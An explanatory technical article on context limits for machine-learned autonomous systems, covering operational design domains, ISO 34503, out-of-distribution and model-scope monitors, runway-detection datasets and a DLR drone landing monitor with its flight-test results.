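# Limiting what learned autonomous systems may do according to their operating context

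## How a context limit works

Self-driving cars, delivery robots, experimental landing aids for aircraft and software agents all act through machine-learned components, whose behaviour developers fit to data rather than write out as rules. A context limit restricts what such a system may do according to the conditions around it. For example, a car may be allowed to drive itself only on roads its maker has mapped, a drone may have to slow down in fog, and a software agent may get only the tools its task needs. Engineers build these limits with several standard design patterns, which are reusable solutions to recurring problems, each with its own drawbacks and conditions in which it works.

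A context limit might allow a delivery robot to drive on pavements, and only in daylight. *From Concept to Reality* (Thiel, Ziegenbein and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar robot, a four-wheeled vehicle that a team at Hamburg University of Technology built to carry goods through the German town of Lauenburg at no more than 6 km/h. Its specification covers daytime with good visibility, and rain or snow light enough to see through. The team deliberately kept these limits narrow because they had to show that the safety systems worked in every condition the specification allowed.

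The Lauenburg robot detected obstacles by applying fixed thresholds to laser and depth-camera measurements, but the example robot uses a learned model to classify the pavement ahead in each camera image as clear or blocked. Nobody walks beside the example robot, whereas the Lauenburg permit required an attendant.

### The four parts

A context limit needs a description of the permitted conditions, a signal that shows whether they hold, a rule for what the system may do when they hold, and a response for when they fail. *Mobile Robots on Sidewalks*, by Thiel, Ziegenbein and colleagues, reports a condition from the Lauenburg approval process that has all four parts. The permitted condition is a stable Bluetooth link between the robot and its remote control, and monitoring equipment signals whether the link is stable. The robot may drive while the link holds and must stop if it drops or becomes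 unstable.

"Daylight" is hard to define as a condition because it could mean that the sun is above the horizon, which a clock and an almanac can establish, or that enough light reaches the camera, which requires a light meter. At noon in an unlit underpass, only the first is true. If the designers used the first definition but the model depends on the second, the robot may drive with too little light for its camera even when the clock is correct. The other parts of the limit can also fail. A light meter can get dirty, a rule can permit full speed where walking pace would be wiser, and a robot that stops immediately at dusk may stop in the middle of a crossing.

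A system's operational design domain (ODD), a term from the car industry, is the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to operate, such as place, weather, time of day and traffic. An ODD exit is the moment when actual conditions fall outside that set. People other than the designers also set such conditions. The Lauenburg approval conditions ruled out heavy rain, snowfall, ice, heavy fog and darkness, although the specification allowed light snow. The local traffic authority also restricted automated driving to particular areas, on or beside roads with a speed limit of 30 km/h. MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'* reports that cities limit where delivery robots may go: San Francisco confines them to its less busy parts, Toronto has kept them off its pavements since 2021, and Chicago has banned them from two small areas.

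The rule can restrict operation as well as allow or forbid it. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, propose a reduced domain for when the surroundings or the machine itself have deteriorated but restricted operation is still safe. Their own example is a robot that carries small packages. The daylight robot could drop to half speed at dusk and stop only when it is dark. If even restricted operation is unsafe, the system should enter a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as being stopped out of everyone's way.

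An emergency stop differs from a context limit, though it may use the same brakes. It is a command from a person or an automatic device that halts the system after danger has been noticed. The Lauenburg robot has an onboard stop button, a remote stop switch and fail-safe brakes. At 6 km/h, with the deceleration of 3.5 m/s² that German rules require, it stops within about 40 cm once the brakes engage. But somebody has to notice the danger first, and a robot that keeps driving as it gets dark may show no sign of trouble until it hits something. The daylight limit responds to the loss of daylight itself, whether or not anything has gone wrong yet.

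### Why the practice for ordinary machines does not carry over

Engineers limited machines to certain operating conditions long before machines contained learned models. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, describe a system that is safe within a certain temperature range. Its makers build the physical parts for that range, and a simple sensor check shows when the system has left it. If the sensors miss something, the operator can step in, because he or she understands the surroundings in broadly the same way as the designers did. Ryan and McDermid argue that a system acting through machine learning has neither such a simple check nor such an operator.

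Losing the operator matters because an operator can respond to hazards the designers overlooked. A forklift driver who finds the warehouse full of smoke will stop, even if no manual mentions smoke. Without the driver, someone has to anticipate the smoke. Osborne and Hawkins conclude that designers of an autonomous system need a fuller account of hazardous situations before operation begins, and that a complete account may be unattainable for a complex, open environment. The Lauenburg team faced only part of this problem. Its robot never relied on context limits alone, because an attendant with a driving licence and training on the robot had to watch it constantly in automated mode.

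No sensor can detect whether a pavement image is one that the model gets wrong. A classifier returns one of its labels for any image it receives, and Ryan and McDermid show a widely used object detector, YOLO v5, labelling street art on a building as a bus. Many models attach a confidence score to the label, but the score is a poor guide to whether the label is right because neural networks are often excessively confident when they are wrong, as Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*.

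Some conditions can still be checked with an ordinary sensor. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a driving system meant only for motorways, in daytime and good weather. Satellite positioning can establish whether the vehicle is on a motorway, but checking light, fog and rain may be left to computer vision, and if the vision software is learned, its errors become errors of the check. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) illustrates the value of a simple check with a calculation. Suppose half of all uses outside the permitted conditions happen because the vehicle has left Germany, and a location check catches 99% of those. That check alone then catches 0.5 × 0.99, or 49.5%, of all uses outside the permitted conditions. The inputs are assumptions of a kind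 that data and expert opinion can support, so an engineer can use the result in a safety argument. For more advanced detectors, which have to recognise out-of-scope inputs in general, the paper identifies no reasonable way to justify an absolute figure, because nobody has a representative sample of such inputs.

### What was permitted, what was learned, what comes out right

Three sets are easy to confuse here, and much of the difficulty with context limits comes from the gaps between them.

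The ODD is a set of conditions. To compare it with a model's inputs, Dario and colleagues translate it into the set of all images that comply with those conditions. For the robot, these are all the pictures its camera could take on a permitted pavement in daylight.

The training distribution is the range of inputs that the training data represent. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that differs from those data. Developers need not write the training distribution down, and it may not match the operating conditions they state. *Setting AI in context* (2022) observes that developers often confine a model to certain surroundings implicitly, by selecting data. The robot's developers may write "daylight, all year" but collect their photographs between May and September. Training data can also fall outside the stated conditions. Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 synthetic training images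 for a runway detector against the ODD they had defined. Only 7,868 of the images, about 64%, lay inside it, and the team discarded the rest before training.

The model scope is the set of inputs on which a given model is correct. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define it formally as the set of all x for which f(x) = Ω(x), where f(x) is the model's output for an input x and Ω(x) is the true answer. The scope is specific to one model, so retraining the robot's classifier will probably change it even if the ODD and the photographs stay the same. It is also theoretical, since determining it in full would require the true answer for every possible input.

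The robot can meet trouble at each of these borders:

- At eight on a November evening the robot is still out, because a delivery ran late. The image from its camera is outside the ODD. It makes no difference whether the model would have classified it correctly; the robot should not be driving.
- On a clear January noon, on a permitted pavement, the low sun throws long black shadows of trees across the paving. This is inside the ODD, but the summer photographs contain nothing like it, so the image is an OOD input.
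- In July the robot approaches a glass bus shelter. The training set holds hundreds of such shelters in the same light, and the model still classifies the way ahead as clear. The input is familiar and the output is wrong.

The last case is plausible. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* mentions robots smashing into glass bus shelters, though a collision alone does not show whether a model, a sensor or the route planning was at fault. Familiar inputs do not guarantee correct outputs either. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that a training set often contains examples that the finished model misclassifies.

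The model may well get the January image right, because a good classifier may have learned enough about paving to ignore shadows. An OOD input is therefore only a reason for suspicion. This matters for the design of a monitor, a component that observes conditions, inputs or outputs during operation and can reject them or trigger a response. A perfect detector of OOD inputs would stop the robot in front of harmless shadows and let it run into the bus shelter. Guérin and colleagues conclude that a monitor should catch the model's errors, and that unfamiliarity is only a proxy for them. Dario and colleagues accept the distinction but keep a place for checks on all three sets, partly because a check on the ODD usually consists of explicit rules, which engineers can verify and certify.

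The category "out of distribution" also has no sharp boundary. Guérin and colleagues tested a classifier trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object, brightening the test images step by step. Accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at a brightness factor of two, 55.2% at three and 37.9% at four, with no clear point at which the images became out of distribution. A monitor that rejected the images at a factor of two would discard about four correct answers for every error it stopped.

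Distribution shift is the corresponding term for a whole stream of inputs. It means that the data arriving after deployment are distributed differently from the training data. The National Academies trace it to three causes, any of which could affect the robot. Its training photographs may miss part of the ODD, as the summer collection did. Its developers may have trained it on simulated pavements that differ from real ones. Or situations that were rare in training may become common, for instance when the operator moves the robot to a route past a rehabilitation clinic with many wheelchair users. In this last case, the error rate rises even if no single image looks strange, because training tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones, and the rare cases now appear every few minutes.

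*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) calls an input "out-of-model-scope" when the internal features on which the model's output normally relies are absent. Under this definition, the output for an in-scope input can still be wrong, which Guérin and colleagues' definition rules out.

### The patterns

Context limits can act at several points in a vehicle's control system. A check on place or weather can keep the model from running. A monitor can discard one of its outputs. Further along, if a proposed action would break a limit, a safety filter replaces it with a permitted one, and a switching arrangement hands control to a backup controller that is simpler and better verified than the learned one.

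A limit applied later in the pipeline can still depend on machine learning. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) describes guardrails on a vehicle's final actions, such as staying in lane or yielding to pedestrians, that rely on earlier predictions about what the surrounding objects are. If the perception model misses a pedestrian, a filter that makes the vehicle yield to pedestrians won't protect that person. The same fog can cause both the model and the limit that guards it to fail, so it matters where each pattern's signal comes from.

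| Pattern | What it observes | What it restricts | Reliance on learned perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of place or time | Position, clock | Whether the system may operate | None |
| Limit of weather or visibility | Rain, fog, light | Whether it may operate, or how fast | None with a dedicated sensor; full if a camera model judges the weather |
| OOD monitor | The input, against the training data | Use of the model's output | Usually yes: the monitor is itself fitted to data |
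| Model-scope monitor | The model's internal values and outputs | Use of a single output | Yes |
| Safety filter | The proposed action and the system's surroundings | Individual actions | None for a speed cap; high for distance to pedestrians if a model detects them |
| Backup controller | Closeness to a limit, or a monitor's alarm | Which controller is in command | Depends on the source of the alarm |
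| Reduced speed or authority | Worsening conditions, faults, uncertainty | Speed and choice of manoeuvres | Depends on the signal |
| Move to a minimal risk condition | ODD exit or serious failure | Continued operation | Low for stopping on the spot; higher for finding a safe place to stop |
| Task limits for software agents | The assigned task and each requested tool | Tools, files and accounts within reach | None for a fixed list; yes if a model judges each request |
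| Emergency stop | Danger that a person or device has noticed | All further action | None for a button; possible for an automatic trigger |

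## Defining the permitted operating conditions

A limit such as "daylight only" is useful only if it is precise enough to check. Engineers in the car and aircraft industries have spent years working out how to define such limits, and they still disagree about what an operational design domain (ODD) describes and how much detail it needs.

### Two definitions and a missing format

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International that sorts driving automation into levels. J3016 defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features.

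The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) used most of this wording in its guidance on AI. However, its ODD applies to the component that contains the learned model, not the whole system, as Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*. The difference matters when a system has several ways of sensing. If the delivery robot also had a laser scanner good enough to steer by at night, an ODD for the whole robot could include darkness. The camera model's ODD would still end at dusk, so the designers would need a rule to stop the robot relying on the camera after that.

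Neither definition specifies how to write an ODD or how to tell when it is complete. *Setting AI in context* reports interviews with 13 people involved in automated driving, most of them at suppliers and car makers. All of them accepted SAE's definition but complained that ODDs had no standard format. Specifications used phrases such as "good weather conditions" that nobody could define precisely. Teams often failed to record which statements about the surroundings were assumptions, and they had no accepted way of arguing that an ODD was complete. One interviewee's team started from the intended use and identified the conditions it implied, while another's started from a draft ODD and worked out which uses would fit. Some developers started with a very narrow ODD and widened it in small steps, which could make development slow and the system overcautious. These findings describe practice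 as of 2022, and the sample was small and came mostly from one supplier.

### Attributes, ranges and exclusions

In August 2023, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a common format, ISO 34503 (*Road Vehicles*). The standard applies to vehicles that drive themselves under limited conditions. ISO lists this first edition as the published version.

An ODD in this format has three top-level headings. Scenery covers whatever stays in place, such as roads, junctions and traffic lights. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and data connections. Dynamic elements cover the other road users and the vehicle itself. Each heading branches into more specific attributes, and the author has to say how to measure every attribute used. "Light rain", for example, is defined as rainfall below 2.5 mm per hour.

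Whoever defines the operating conditions can include a condition, exclude it or make it depend on another. For example, the developer of a shuttle bus that serves a business park might include the park as a zone, exclude the multi-storey car park, and allow 70 km/h on dry roads but only 40 km/h in rain (the two speeds are ISO's example). A condition can also have a time limit, such as no more than two minutes of heavy rain.

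Omissions can be dangerous under these rules. An ODD that includes a zone also includes everything inside it that is not explicitly excluded, so an unlit underpass in the business park belongs to the shuttle's ODD even if nobody thought about it. An ODD that includes a general attribute also includes all its predefined subdivisions, so listing "rainfall" without a limit permits operation in a cloudburst.

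Conditional statements are necessary because a list of separate ranges permits every combination of values within them. When Osborne and Hawkins analysed the safety of their package-carrying robot, they found that it would be effectively blind if the light level was 11 lux or less, the artificial lighting was out of order and the infrared camera was broken. An ODD that set a separate limit for each of these could still permit this dangerous combination.

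ISO also distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the real conditions in the place where the vehicle will work. The shuttle's ODD may exclude snow even though it snows at the business park, so the developer has to provide a safe response for snowy days. The standard sets no requirements for monitoring, such as how the vehicle should detect snow.

### A specification for landing on a runway

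Cappi and colleagues develop an ODD step by step for an aircraft that uses a nose camera to help it land. A learned detector draws a box around the runway in each image. A second stage finds the runway's corners, and conventional geometry then gives the aircraft's position.

They started from the "generic landing approach cone" defined in *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the training images. The cone sets ranges for six quantities. Distance and two path angles give the aircraft's position relative to the aiming point, a marked spot 300 m beyond the start of the runway. Yaw, pitch and roll give its orientation. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) revised the ranges and some of the reference points used to measure them.

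| Quantity | Original cone (2023) | Revised cone (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the aiming point | 280 to 6,000 m before the start of the runway |
| Vertical path angle | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Lateral path angle | Up to 4° either side | Up to 3° either side |
| Yaw | Up to 10° either way | Up to 24° either way; 18.5° in the last 2,500 m |
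| Pitch | −8° to 0° | −15° to +5° |
| Roll | Up to 10° either way | Up to 30° either way; 15° from 4,500 m; 10° from 2,500 m |

Because the position limits are angles, the permitted space narrows as the aircraft approaches. In the original cone, at 3 nautical miles (about 5.6 km), the aircraft may fly up to 390 m to either side of the centreline, at a height of roughly 210 to 370 m. At the near end, about 150 m from the aiming point, it must be no more than 10 m off the centreline and between 6 and 10 m up.

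Cappi and colleagues added conditions that the cone does not cover. The runway must have a "piano", the row of painted stripes near its start. The aircraft must be inside the approach cone of only one runway, because a detector alone can hardly choose between two parallel runways. Nothing may hide any part of the runway. The landing must take place in clear daylight, without cloud or rain.

The team limited the ODD to daylight and fair weather because they made their images with Google Earth Studio, which could not simulate bad weather or a realistic night. They later connected a flight simulator that can produce both, which removed the original reason for the restriction. The single-runway condition made the task easier but excluded airports with two or more runways, which handle 80% of commercial air traffic, according to Bougacha and colleagues. Their revision covers such airports but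 still requires fair weather, partly because some of their image sources cannot show anything else.

Some of the conditions conflict. An aircraft 150 m from the aiming point has already flown past the start of the runway, so its forward-facing camera cannot see the whole runway. The visibility condition therefore excludes the shortest distances in the permitted range. The revised cone avoids this problem by ending 280 m before the runway starts. It also makes the permitted roll depend on distance, so the aircraft may bank by 20° at 5 km but not at 2 km.

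Even with numerical limits, it can be hard to tell whether an image is inside the ODD. Bougacha and colleagues found that the same coordinates correspond to slightly different positions in different image generators, so a point near the edge of the cone may be inside it in one generator and outside it in another. The angles also affect each other, because rolling an aircraft and then pitching it changes its yaw relative to the runway. The team added tolerance margins and a category called "Extended ODD" for images in which some value exceeds its limit but stays within twice that limit.

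### Why a third of the images fell outside

Only about 64% of the training images that Dario and colleagues checked lie inside the cone, although one would expect nearly all of them to, since the cone guided their production. The researchers could check only the six ranges in the cone, because the images come with a record of the aircraft's position and attitude but not of the weather or light.

Cappi and colleagues had reported that the training positions span the whole cone. Both findings can be true, since images can cover the whole cone and also extend beyond it. A developer therefore has to check separately that the data cover all of the ODD and that they stay within it.

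Some images may fall outside the ranges because of how Ducoffe and colleagues generated the approaches. They took the centre of each range and added Gaussian noise, which occasionally produces values beyond any fixed limit. Small overshoots add up across six quantities. If each quantity independently stayed within its range in 93% of images, all six would do so in only about 65% (0.93⁶). This explanation is plausible but not established. Dario and colleagues see the mismatch as a sign of how difficult it is to work with a single definition of the ODD.

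Writing a specification did not keep all the data within it, whatever the cause. Somebody had to compare the two to find the images outside the specification, which was possible only because the ODD consisted of numbers and every image had matching numbers attached. Nobody could have counted those images if the specification had said "a normal approach" or if the images had come without flight data. The data also influenced the specification, since the daylight condition was included because of limits in the image generator.

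### How much detail to include

An aircraft approaching a runway meets few objects, and aviation standards fix the appearance of the most important ones, but an office or a street contains far more that could matter. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) set out a method for such places that was developed at the University of York. They replace the ODD with an "operational domain model", which defines the scope within which developers can show that the system is acceptably safe when acting autonomously.

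The developers first state what the system does by itself. An office delivery robot may drive itself but depend on a person to load the packages. They then describe the domain, including things the robot may encounter that have nothing to do with its deliveries. Next they write operating scenarios, which are sequences of events within the domain, such as a robot and a person approaching the same corner from opposite directions. Lastly, they assemble evidence that the domain description covers every feature that could affect safety in enough detail, and that they have identified the relevant scenarios.

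Deciding how much detail to include is difficult. Hawkins and colleagues point out that listing "doors" is too vague for an office robot, because some laser scanners cannot detect a translucent door. A shuttle bus in a pedestrian area needs separate entries for children and adults. But each new distinction multiplies the combinations to analyse, and too many make the analysis unmanageable.

Osborne and Hawkins start with a rough model of the operating conditions and add detail only when a safety analysis calls for it. The first model for their own office robot listed rooms, corridors, stairs and a lift, with working hours and a ban on stairways and toilets. A safety analysis then showed that sensors might not reliably detect certain objects. Once the team had chosen the sensors, they added three of these objects to the model (a cardboard box, an office chair on five castors and a transparent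 container), along with details of the building's lighting. They then tested the sensors and found that no single one could detect all three objects in every kind of light. They used the results to work out which of the robot's sensors must be working when there is no light. The method seems to save effort, but they had tried it on only one application.

The guidance also leaves the interviewees' question about completeness partly unanswered. A scenario that nobody identified will get no safety measures of its own, so Hawkins and colleagues recommend simulations, reviews by people with varied experience, and comparison with records from systems already in use. These steps can reduce the number of overlooked scenarios but cannot show that none remain. The guidance deals separately with what the system should do outside its domain.

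### Does the model share the written domain?

All these methods describe the world in terms that people use, such as doors, rain and painted stripes. Ryan and McDermid object that a learned model works with arrays of numbers, so the conditions that make it fail may not be those that would trouble a person. Fog may have little effect on a particular classifier, while a condition that nobody would think to list causes it to fail. They point to the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an automated car failed to recognise a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The software kept changing its classification and losing information about the pedestrian's path, a fault that adding "pedestrians" to an ODD would not have corrected.

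Ryan and McDermid conclude that a more detailed operational design domain (ODD), with more edge cases and more training data, will "plug a few more holes", but the cost may exceed the benefit. The extra detail could even do harm if people take it as evidence that the model is reliable throughout the domain.

Their short position paper has no experiment, but the runway research offers some evidence for the mismatch. Bougacha and colleagues rendered the same landing scenarios with five image generators and trained a detector on the output of each. The detector trained only on images from X-Plane, a flight simulator, did well on other X-Plane images and poorly on those from the other four sources. The written ODD was the same for all five and contains no condition about how a generator draws tarmac. This detector could therefore handle a much narrower range of images than the ODD covers.

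In another experiment, they trained one detector to find only runways inside the ODD, then tested it on 8,178 runways in the band just outside. It still found 4,632 of them, more than half. This is unsurprising, because a runway looks much the same on either side of the 3° limit. A second detector, trained on runways from both regions, found 7,808, or about 95%.

The second detector scored lower on runways strictly inside the ODD, 0.63 against 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of that gap comes from the scoring, which counts every detection of a runway just outside the ODD as a mistake. When the team stopped penalising such detections, the two detectors scored almost the same. Discarding all the images outside the ODD, as Dario and colleagues did, may therefore throw away useful training examples near the boundary. All these tests used synthetic images, so the size of either effect with a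 real camera is unknown.

A written ODD is still useful despite the mismatch, because developers need one before there is any model to examine. They use it to decide which airports, distances and weather to collect images of. Cappi and colleagues turn it into requirements on the data, such as covering the full range of each quantity and matching a specified distribution. Testers also use it to choose test conditions. ISO calls for tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it, including attempts to switch the system on where it should stay off.

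A written ODD also helps settle who is responsible for what. A city can compare it with its streets before buying a shuttle service, and a user can learn where not to rely on the vehicle. Under the ISO standard, as Cappi and colleagues read it, the designers must ensure that the system operates only within its ODD and is off everywhere else. After a crash, investigators can check the document to see whether the maker had claimed that the vehicle could handle the conditions at the time, which they could not learn from a map of the model's inner workings.

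Ryan and McDermid accept that the written operational design domain (ODD) shapes training and testing, and their own procedure begins with one. They disagree with current practice about where to direct further effort. Their objection applies most strongly to treating compliance with the ODD as proof that the model's output is correct, and much less to using the ODD to define what developers must test and what they promise.

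The proposed alternative is to probe the trained model to find the conditions in which it works. Engineers would then compare these conditions with the written domain to find gaps. For each gap, they would first ask whether another part of the system could make it safe, and would retrain the model only if the risk was severe and no other measure dealt with it better.

Cappi and colleagues suggest a check of this kind for the runway detector. They divide the visible features of an image into those essential to a runway, such as its shape and markings; those that support the identification, such as a control tower; and those that should make no difference, such as the colour of the surrounding vegetation. Engineers could then use methods for explaining a model's output to see which features it relied on. If a correct detection depended on the colour of the grass, the model would have a bias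 to remove, even though the image was inside the ODD.

Ryan and McDermid are unsure how feasible the full approach would be. Engineers would have to translate patterns in the model's numbers into conditions that a safety analyst could recognise, and might have to repeat the work each time they retrained the model.

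## Checking in operation that the permitted conditions hold

A written operational design domain (ODD) limits a system only if something compares the written conditions with the actual ones while the system is running. An ODD monitor does this automatically. It reads sensors, applies the written rules and switches the learned function on or off.

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes such a monitor, which researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) built for a drone that stood in for an air taxi. The aircraft must not land if anyone is on the landing pad, so a downward-facing camera photographs the pad before landing and a neural network draws a box around each person it finds. The monitor checks whether the network is operating under its permitted conditions, which determines whether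 its output can be used.

### From sensor readings to a decision

The monitor starts with readings of the aircraft's position, speed and tilt, which do not depend on the camera. Satellite positioning gives height above a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, so the software looks up the elevation of the terrain below and subtracts it to get the height above the ground.

The monitor compares each reading with a limit. Since EASA's operational design domain (ODD) covers only the learned component, Torens and colleagues set separate, wider limits for the whole aircraft, called its "operational domain". Their drone could therefore fly in conditions in which its person detector was not relied on.

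| Quantity | Whole aircraft | Person detector | Why the detector needs the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m | People cover fewer pixels from higher up |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s | Fast flight can blur the image |
| Camera tilt | Up to 45° either way | Up to 10° either way | Tilt changes how a person looks from above |
| Place | The airfield at Cochstedt | Four overlapping zones on the airfield | The background stays plain |

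The team chose the detector's limits based on the available training data and their own judgement. The detector's output is disregarded below the lower height limit of 20 m, so something else would have to detect a person who walks onto the pad while a landing aircraft descends through that height range.

Four zones, each for a different part of the mission, limit where the drone may fly, as does a "tube" around the planned route. The monitor reports whether the drone is inside each of these, close to its edge or outside. The drone also has a limited time to reach each waypoint. A timer starts at each waypoint and resets when the drone comes within a set distance of the next one. In one flight, the monitor reported that the drone took too long to reach the fourth waypoint and never came close enough to the ninth.

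In the last step, a software switch marks the network's boxes as trustworthy only if every reading is within its limit and the image passes a separate comparison with the training images. In the design for an air taxi, a warning light comes on when the monitor rejects an image, and a counter shows how many it has rejected in the last 30 seconds. The pilot always sees the camera picture and can look for people without the network's help.

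### Thresholds, delays and warning time

A single threshold causes trouble when a reading hovers around it. Suppose the delivery robot that may drive only in daylight must stop when the light falls below 300 lux. At dusk, under a row of trees, the reading could cross 300 several times a minute, and the robot would keep stopping and starting. Engineers usually prevent this with two thresholds and a delay, an arrangement called hysteresis. The robot might stop below 300 lux but start again only after the reading has stayed above 400 for a full minute.

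The robot should wait longer before restarting when it re-enters the ODD than before stopping when it leaves. Waiting a minute to restart delays the parcel by a minute, but waiting a minute to stop means driving for a minute in poor light. A short delay before stopping can still make sense, because a single dark reading may be a glitch in the light meter.

Designers can also keep the learned function off for good after the aircraft leaves its ODD. Torens and colleagues point out that an aircraft that often leaves its ODD would then rarely be able to use the function. Its designers would have to improve the model, provide a fallback that works nearly as well, or restrict the operation so that exits become rare. If they let the function turn back on, they have to prevent it from switching on and off rapidly. The paper also repeats advice to reduce a function gradually, so that the aircraft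 does not lose it all at once without warning.

A monitor that reacts only at the boundary reacts too late, since the vehicle will be outside before anybody can respond. The warning has to come earlier by at least

d = v·t + v²/(2a) + e

where v is the speed, t the time that the pilot or backup system needs to respond, a the deceleration and e the possible error in the measured position. Take a drone flying towards a fence at 10 m/s, with a pilot who needs 5 seconds, braking at 2.5 m/s² and a position error of 3 m. The warning distance is 50 + 20 + 3, or 73 m. (These inputs are illustrative, not measurements.)

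Warning margins can use up much of a narrow ODD. If the DLR drone descended at 3 m/s and the pilot again needed 5 seconds, the warning would have to come 15 m above the lower limit, which is half of the permitted height band, even without allowing for braking. A similar margin below the upper limit, for a climbing drone, would take up the other half.

ASTM F3269-21, an industry standard for monitors that switch from a complex function to a safer one, gives only general guidance on thresholds. Torens and colleagues say it leaves designers to decide when and how to switch. They suggest several warning levels before the boundary, with enough time between them for a person or a recovery system to act.

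How much warning is possible depends on the condition. An almanac gives the time of sunset years ahead. A map shows where the permitted road ends, so a car travelling at 30 m/s can have more than a minute's notice of a boundary 2 km away. The car may have only seconds' notice of a fog bank. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* presents a way to train a monitor to predict, from a sequence of observations, whether the system is about to leave its ODD. This might provide earlier warnings, but the monitor would also be a learned component, and somebody would have to show that its predictions are reliable.

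### What the flight tests found

In October 2022, the DLR team flew the drone twelve times over mannequins on the airfield at Cochstedt and collected 6,993 images. They picked 587 at random and hand-marked the 684 objects that the network should have found. They measured precision (the share of the network's boxes that matched a marked object) and recall (the share of marked objects that the network found).

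Across all flights, precision was 0.74 and recall 0.51, so the network missed about half of the mannequins. When the team kept only the images taken within the limits on height, speed and camera tilt, precision rose to 0.96 and recall to 0.87.

The improvement is large, but much of it comes from the test plan. Six of the twelve flights deliberately broke at least one limit, most of them by a wide margin. One flew at 80 m, and two had the camera tilted by 45°. An ordinary flight would spend far less time outside the ODD, so a monitor would have fewer bad results to remove. Tests at extreme values also give little indication of where the boundary should be, since the network could still work well at 55 m or already work badly at 45 m.

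Even inside the ODD, the network missed about one mannequin in eight. If a real air taxi relied on a single image, it could land on somebody the network had missed. A hovering aircraft can take many pictures of the same pad, which helps if the errors vary from one image to the next, but not if the network keeps missing the same person.

In the 2025 paper, the researchers write that monitoring the ODD safeguards the learned component against unsuitable images. In an earlier paper from the same project, *Ensuring Safety of Machine Learning Components Using Operational Design Domain*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues wrote that detecting images outside the ODD reduced the number of misdetections but "cannot safeguard the ML component". The earlier wording fits the numbers better, because the monitor removed many bad results but left others that would make a landing unsafe.

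The twelfth flight showed why a monitor also has to check the condition of the sensors. The team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a fault. The drone flew at 40 m and 5 m/s with the camera pointing straight down, so its height, speed and tilt were all within their limits, but the pictures were blurred. A simple measure of how many sharp edges an image contains revealed the fault, since it was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 in the images from flights without it. Average brightness and colour saturation hardly differed, so a check on those alone would have missed the blur.

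The team ran these tests in good daylight over a plain background and has not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot. It also did not run the monitor and the network on independent hardware, which matters for certification because a single computer fault could then disable both. The chosen limits separated easier images from harder ones, but the team has not tested how an aircraft would behave if the monitor could abort a landing by itself.

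### When the check needs a camera too

A system can check limits on place, time, duration and speed without learned perception. A satellite receiver can lose its signal and a map can be out of date, but engineers can test for these faults without having to evaluate a neural network. Weather limits are harder to check because the readings are difficult to get. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) lists numerical conditions for a car that parks itself. Rain is heavy from 7.7 mm an hour, for example, and the worst of five fog classes begins when visibility drops below 60 m. The car can easily compare a reading with these thresholds, but without a visibility meter it has to estimate the fog from its camera images.

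When a learned model makes that estimate, its errors affect the limit, and the National Academies warn that these errors could threaten the system's safety. Rain, fog and poor light make camera images ambiguous, so a detector for these conditions has to work with the images that are hardest to interpret. A learned detector may also rely on the wrong cue. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. A fog detector could likewise learn to recognise the grey autumn mornings on which its developers photographed fog, and then miss fog on a summer evening.

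A fog detector and a pedestrian detector that share a camera may fail in the same scenes. Suppose, for illustration, that the fog detector misses 10% of foggy scenes and the pedestrian detector fails in 20% of them. If the errors are independent, both fail in 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%, of foggy scenes. If the fog detector fails only in scenes where the pedestrian detector also fails, both fail in 10%. Testers would need to run both detectors on the same foggy scenes to find out how often they fail together, because measuring each separately would not show this. Detecting fog with a separate visibility sensor would make joint failures less likely.

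The rules that define the permitted conditions can also be machine-learned. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refined the limits for their parking system by fitting a decision tree, a set of if-then rules learned from examples, to records of simulated driving. Two of the published rules conflict. Under the same conditions of lighting, fog and sun, one places any speed above about 44 km/h outside the ODD, while the other allows speeds above about 57 km/h unless the rain is very heavy. A car doing 60 km/h in dry weather meets the conditions of both. Because the rules are written out, an engineer could see such a conflict and correct it before a monitor used them.

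At run time, the method estimates how likely the detector is to be right, and how uncertain that estimate is, rather than only checking whether the permitted conditions hold. It uses a probability model that combines the measured conditions with evidence about the training data and the detector. A car could use the estimate to slow down gradually as conditions get worse, but designers would still have to choose the value at which the car stops, and the estimate depends on how accurately the conditions are measured.

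The monitor needs as much care as the function it guards. In *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues describe integrating a monitor into electric aircraft made by the German company Volocopter, and treat the monitor's correct operation as critical to safety. A few comparisons of height and speed are simple enough to review line by line, which is a good reason to use them where they are sufficient.

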